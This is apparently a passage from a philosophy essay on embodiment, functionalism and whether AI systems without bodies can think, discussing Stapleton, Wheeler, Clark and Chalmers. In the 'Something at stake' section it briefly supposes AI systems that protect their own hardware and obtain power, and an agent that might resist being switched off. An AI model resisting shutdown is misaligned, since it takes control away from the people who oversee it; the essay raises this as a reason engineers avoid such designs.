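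Stapleton emphasises that both kinds of network ended up with equivalent timing mechanisms. A description of only what the finished controllers did would not explain why one kind was easier to adapt to its surroundings. She thinks a theory of cognition should explain this kind of adaptability, so it has to describe how the gas interacts with the units.

The GasNets were computer models in which numbers stood in for nitric oxide, so the experiment is evidence both that diffusing gas has a useful role and that something other than gas can play it. The result also concerns how quickly evolution finds a solution, not what state a finished controller is in. The advantage isn't general, since GasNets evolved less readily than another type of network on a simple task that needed no internal timer.

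Adrian Thompson's experiment (not the Evan Thompson who wrote with Stapleton) is harder for a functionalist to accommodate, because it took place in real hardware. He evolved designs for a chip whose switches can be reset to connect its logic gates in different ways, scoring each design by how well the physical chip told two tones apart. The successful design did not use the gates for logic at all. Disabling the roughly one quarter of the array's cells that contributed to the result ruined it, yet some of these cells had no connection to the main part of the circuit. The design relied on physical properties of that piece of silicon which no circuit diagram would show.

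Stapleton concludes that in evolved systems there may be no clear division between the procedure and the hardware that carries it out. An engineer who copied the circuit diagram onto another chip could not assume the copy would work. If brains and bodies evolved in the same opportunistic way, a functional description that leaves out their chemistry may leave out part of how they think.

This is a good reason to distrust tidy diagrams of the mind, but it doesn't show that only one chip could do the job, since an ordinary circuit can also distinguish two tones. Experimenters have since used another kind of programmable chip to evolve circuits that work in several different areas of the chip, so evolution can favour designs that don't depend on the quirks of one area.

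### Finer roles are still roles

A functionalist can accept nearly everything Stapleton says about detail. If the diffusion of a gas matters to cognition, it matters because of what it does, and a good enough functional description will include that. Wheeler (2010) makes this point about neural networks in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*. Their useful properties, such as coping with noisy input, may depend on mathematical relations between units that are too fine-grained for everyday psychological terms to capture. Those relations are still functional, and different materials can realise them. A phone running the right software could even realise them outside the body.

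Stapleton concedes that other materials could in principle play the same roles. She calls her position "nanofunctionalist" and denies that it is biologically chauvinist. She leaves open whether it implies multiple realizability, but it is hard to see how the same function could occur in different materials without it. She also says that her argument concerns the machinery behind flexible behaviour, not states such as beliefs and memories. It therefore leaves Clark's claim about the three accountants largely intact. But it does make substitution look much harder in practice, because a replacement for a human body might have to reproduce a lot of chemistry.

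Biology provides some evidence that different mechanisms can do the same job. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that cognitive processes are distinctive, so they should depend on equally distinctive lower-level processes, which in our case are neural. Wheeler responds with the example of an enzyme that breaks down alcohol. Vertebrates and fruit flies each evolved one separately, and the two have unrelated sequences, different structures and different chemical reactions. The example refutes the general principle, but breaking down alcohol is much simpler than thinking, so it doesn't show that the same is true of minds.

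It is still difficult to decide how much detail counts. Robert Rupert, a critic of the extended mind, points out that people remember pairs of words better if they make up the connection themselves. A notebook need not show this effect, so Rupert concludes that consulting one isn't remembering. Wheeler asks us to imagine a person who stores and recalls information normally but lacks the effect. She would fascinate psychologists, but they would not say that she had no memory.

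Odder's memory for carried digits may also have quirks that Ada's scratchpad lacks. If someone interrupts the sum, Odder may forget the 2, while Ada's will still be on the page. By Wheeler's reasoning, this difference wouldn't show that only one of them was doing arithmetic. But Clark needs to show more than that, because he claims the two could be in the same accounting states, and two systems can both have memory and still differ psychologically.

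A description can also be too coarse. Mark Sprevak imagines a Martian with an unused program in its head for calculating dates in the Mayan calendar. The program seems to be part of the Martian's mind. If location doesn't matter, the same program unused on someone's desktop computer should be part of that person's mind, which is absurd. Wheeler replies that being inside a head doesn't make something mental, so the Martian's program may not count either. He needs an independent standard for what is cognitive, wherever it is located.

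Wheeler's 2014 chapter considers one candidate standard, adapted from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who held that intelligence consists in manipulating symbols according to rules. Ada's sum would easily meet it. The standard helps much less with seeing depth or tasting a drink, where the case for bodily detail is strongest. All Wheeler says about conscious experience is that functionalism may be unable to explain it, and that extending the mind beyond the head doesn't make this problem worse.

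## What does the argument imply for AI systems without bodies?

In *Pressing the Flesh*, Clark does not discuss AI systems without bodies. He expects his definition of the body to change how we think about "possible embodied intelligences", but his examples are minds with virtual bodies, scattered bodies or several bodies at once, and all of them still have something that senses and acts.

Clark thinks a mind like ours could have a very different body, but he leaves open whether it could exist without anything that plays a body's role.

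Functionalism doesn't settle the matter either. It implies that anything that plays the right roles will do, but not which roles a mind needs. Odder, an accountant, remembers the carried digits that Ada writes down, and one can imagine the rest of the sum being done internally too. That seems harmless for arithmetic, but it is much less clear that a system could see depth, or feel present in a room, without anything that plays the part of eyes and limbs.

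### A chatbot, a software agent and a robot

Clark's list of bodily roles gives fairly clear results for some of the systems below, though he did not write it with AI in mind and does not apply it to them.

A language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Someone types a question, the model produces an answer, and the exchange ends. By Clark's criteria the model has no body, because nothing it does changes what it receives and it gets no information about what its answer led to.

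A language model, however, produces its answer piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. If it works through Ada's sum in steps, the carried 2 will be in its input when it reaches the next column, so the text does the same job as Ada's scratchpad. For this sum, it is hard to say what Ada gains from having hands. They give her an advantage when the figures are in doubt, because she can go and count the money in the till.

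A software agent is a language model with tools that let it act repeatedly and observe the results. To repair a faulty program, it can open a file, change a line, run the program, read the error message and try again. Opening a file is a little like turning one's head, since it determines what input the agent receives next. The agent does the equivalent, inside a computer, of everything Clark thinks our sense of presence depends on, although this doesn't show that it has such a sense. Since Clark accepts virtual bodies, it is reasonable to say that the agent has one.

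The claim is weaker in two respects. An agent's tools may change from one job to the next, so it can't rely on them as the brain relies on the fixed distance between the eyes. Clark also describes the body as the place where "willed action" first affects the world. The agent qualifies if that means action chosen to reach a goal, but nobody knows whether it qualifies if that means conscious intention.

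A robot can play every role on Clark's list, including the one he illustrates with rubber mountings. But so could a fairly simple factory machine with a camera, and few people would say that machine has a mind. The list explains what a body is, so it can't show that something with a body thinks or that something without one doesn't.

### Missing action

In a later podcast interview, *Andy Clark on the Extended and Predictive Mind* (Carroll, 2023), Clark said he didn't think AI systems without bodies would ever achieve "what I would call true understanding", because their grip on reality is not based on perception-action loops. In such a loop, what someone does changes what she perceives, which guides what she does next.

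Clark's example is catching a fly ball in baseball. The fielder can get to the right place without calculating where the ball will land. She runs so that the ball seems to hang motionless in the sky, and adjusts her path whenever it seems to move.

Carroll then asked whether a language model would think very differently if someone put it in a robot and let it explore. Clark thought it would, but he would rather start with a system that learned the basics of cause and effect by acting, more as a child does. He also called this an empirical question and said that putting a language model in a good enough robot might turn out to be like "giving a baby a super head start".

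In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, Clark (2024) explains why action should matter so much. On his view the brain is also a prediction machine, but it predicts sensory input, and it does this to choose actions. He sees his cat whenever he sees his furniture, yet neither causes the other. If he treads on the cat's tail, wailing and scratching follow, and he learns that treading on the tail causes them. A language model gets only a "verbal fossil trail" of such events. Clark compares it to someone who has a library of the results of every past experiment but can't carry out a new one.

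Being unable to intervene in the world is a real limitation, but it may be less serious than Clark suggests. Intervening is a good way to tell causes from correlations, but reports of other people's interventions contain much of the same information. Someone who has never trodden on a cat can learn from Clark's essay what happens, and most people learn about volcanoes second-hand. Clark would presumably answer that readers understand the sentence about the cat because they have been scratched by something and have trodden on something. His claim must then be that second-hand knowledge requires some earlier first-hand experience. He calls this plausible, but the essay offers no direct evidence for it.

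AI systems have also changed since January 2024, when Clark wrote that these AIs had no practical ability to intervene in the world. *Predictive Minds*, a 2023 paper, similarly compared language models with active inference, the theory that organisms reduce the mismatch between prediction and input either by improving the prediction or by acting on the world. It concluded that the models fitted the theory except that they lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results, and it gave reasons to expect that they would soon have one. Software agents now do, at least inside computers. Developers also train models on the outcomes of the models' own attempts at tasks such as programming, so some of what the models learn comes from acting. If action was what the chatbots Clark described lacked, these newer systems have more of it.

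AI systems without bodies don't learn by handling things, as a child does. In *Active inference goes to school*, a paper on education, Di Paolo, White, Clark and colleagues hold that human learning essentially involves embodied interaction with the material world. They call generative AI "(apparently) disembodied" and, for that reason, somewhat alien. But their claim is about how humans learn, and a different sort of system might learn differently.

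### Who looks things up?

An AI system can also rely on things outside itself, which raises the question of whether it could have something like an extended mind. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) explored this question by building Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions as Clark might. They split 58 of Clark's publications into 7,931 paragraphs and stored these in a database. When someone asks a question, a separate app finds the 20 paragraphs closest to it in meaning and sends them to a language model along with the question.

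The database seems to do for Digital Andy what the notebook does for Otto. Some answers clearly depended on it. When asked about Clark's cat, Lolo, the system answered correctly if it had the relevant paragraph, but the language model's answers without the database didn't indicate that Clark had a cat. In other cases the model did well without the database, such as explaining who Otto was once the researchers told it to impersonate Clark. Smart and colleagues don't think this overlap matters much, since a person who can do long multiplication in her head may still use paper.

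They are more troubled that the app does the looking up. Otto opens his notebook himself, whereas Digital Andy is a "passive recipient" of paragraphs that other software has chosen. They conclude that Digital Andy probably isn't an extended system. This objection does not apply to newer models that themselves determine when to search a database or use a calculator. A note in the paper attributes this reasoning to Smart, the lead author, and adds that the three authors disagree about how much it matters, so it may not be Clark's view.

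If Smart is right, an agent that consults its own notes could resemble Otto in the relevant way without having hands or eyes. This would not show that the agent, like Otto, has beliefs. Smart and colleagues avoid that issue by letting readers treat the whole arrangement as extended computation, whether or not it is a mind.

### Something at stake

Clark thinks the ability to act would not be enough to close the gap between AI systems and humans. Many of the human brain's predictions are about the inside of the body. For example, people get thirsty before they are dangerously short of water, so they can drink in time. These predictions matter to us in a special way because they keep us alive. Clark also mentions that humans share a culture and think of themselves as having beliefs that could be wrong and need testing.

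Clark's emphasis has changed, and he now counts survival, which his 2008 list of bodily roles left out, among the main things AI lacks. But he still describes survival in terms of what it does. He imagines AI systems that protect their own hardware and obtain power as they need it, and he says that none of the missing features is "obviously off-limits" to them. So he objects that AI systems don't act and have nothing at stake, not that they lack flesh.

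Stapleton had already argued that an artificial system would need more than Clark's Larger Mechanism Story provides. A robot with cameras and arms would still have no sense of its own internal condition, and she thinks that sense is probably the basis for anything mattering to it. She quotes William James, who says that if we imagine the world stripped of all the emotion it inspires in us, no part of it would be more important than any other. She says we may need to give a system a "functionally equivalent" internal body for it to have values of its own.

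A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low has something that plays a small part of hunger's role, but hardly anyone would say that it cares about its battery. Stapleton could explain this by pointing out that hunger does much more. It makes food smell better and other tasks harder to concentrate on, and on her account it may even affect what we see. A robot whose battery gauge affected everything it perceived would be a better candidate for caring. Functionalists and their critics would still disagree about whether it cared or only had a more elaborate gauge.

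Most software agents don't even have to keep themselves powered, as a robot vacuum cleaner does, because people keep their servers running. Engineers could make an agent responsible for its own survival, but they have a good reason not to, since it might resist being switched off.

### Thinking without senses

David Chalmers, who developed the extended mind thesis with Clark, is more willing than Clark to accept that there could be thought without a body. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) examines the argument that language models can't think because genuine thought requires senses and they have none. He rejects the premise that thought requires senses, and notes that text input might count as a sense on a broad definition.

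Chalmers starts from the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created in mid-air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, so that he feels nothing. Avicenna thought the man would still be aware that he existed. The man has senses but isn't using them, so Chalmers imagines a pure thinker that has never had senses or even mental images. It might judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

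Chalmers holds that if something seems conceivable, it is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He looks for such a reason in several theories, including the theory that all thinking partly consists of bodily processes. In each case he finds good support only for a weaker claim about some thinking. Even the argument for the extended mind assumes that some thinking happens without outside tools, because it compares Otto's notebook with Inga's memory.

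Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could not fully grasp concepts like red, painful and loud, or arguably walking and dancing, and perhaps not space as we experience it. If it were given language, it could think about Barack Obama or water, because the words would connect it to them through the people who use those words. It would still understand "red" only in part, like Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room.

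This fits surprisingly well with Clark's 2008 paper, which ties experiences of space, orientation and presence most closely to action. The two views may also agree about the sentence in which the cat scratches someone, since it involves pain and bodily action. They differ over the primes. If understanding always requires perception-action loops, Clark needs to explain what those loops contribute to a proof in arithmetic. He might say that human mathematicians first learned to count by handling objects, but that doesn't show that every possible mathematician must learn the same way.

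Chalmers's argument is also limited because it relies on what we can conceive, which is weak evidence about what minds require. Critics can say that we leave out the details and so only seem to conceive of a pure thinker. Even if pure thinkers are possible, it doesn't follow that training a program on text produces one. Chalmers argues only that a lack of senses would not be enough to rule this out.

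### Colours learned from text

As evidence of how much a system can learn about the senses from words, Chalmers cites work by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues on models that learn about colours or spatial directions from text. Such a model represents each colour as a position in a mathematical space, with similar colours close together, so orange should lie nearer to red than to blue. The studies suggest that this layout closely matches the one in models that also process images. Chalmers says that other work has found something similar for actions, and that a model trained only on text needs surprisingly little further training to help control a body.

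These results count against the idea that text teaches a model only which words go together. They are less of a problem for the Special Contribution Story than they may seem, because the people who wrote the text had eyes, and their descriptions of colour reflect what they saw. Similarly, a language model can learn that spirits rise and sink without ever having stood upright. Lakoff and Johnson, who trace such metaphors to human posture, could say that the model learned them from people whose bodies gave rise to them. But if learning from those people's text is enough to acquire the concept, then having the concept doesn't require a body of one's own.

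Matching layouts also can't show that two systems have similar experiences. The studies compare one kind of model with another, and a model that processes images may not experience colour at all. Even a close match with human judgements would not show similar experience, because a person blind from birth can learn that orange is more like red than like blue, and get every such comparison right, without knowing what orange looks like. Likewise, Mary could draw the whole colour map before leaving her room. Dempsey and Shani's strong embodiment is a claim about conscious experience, so they could accept all these findings and still deny that a system without a body has experiences like ours.
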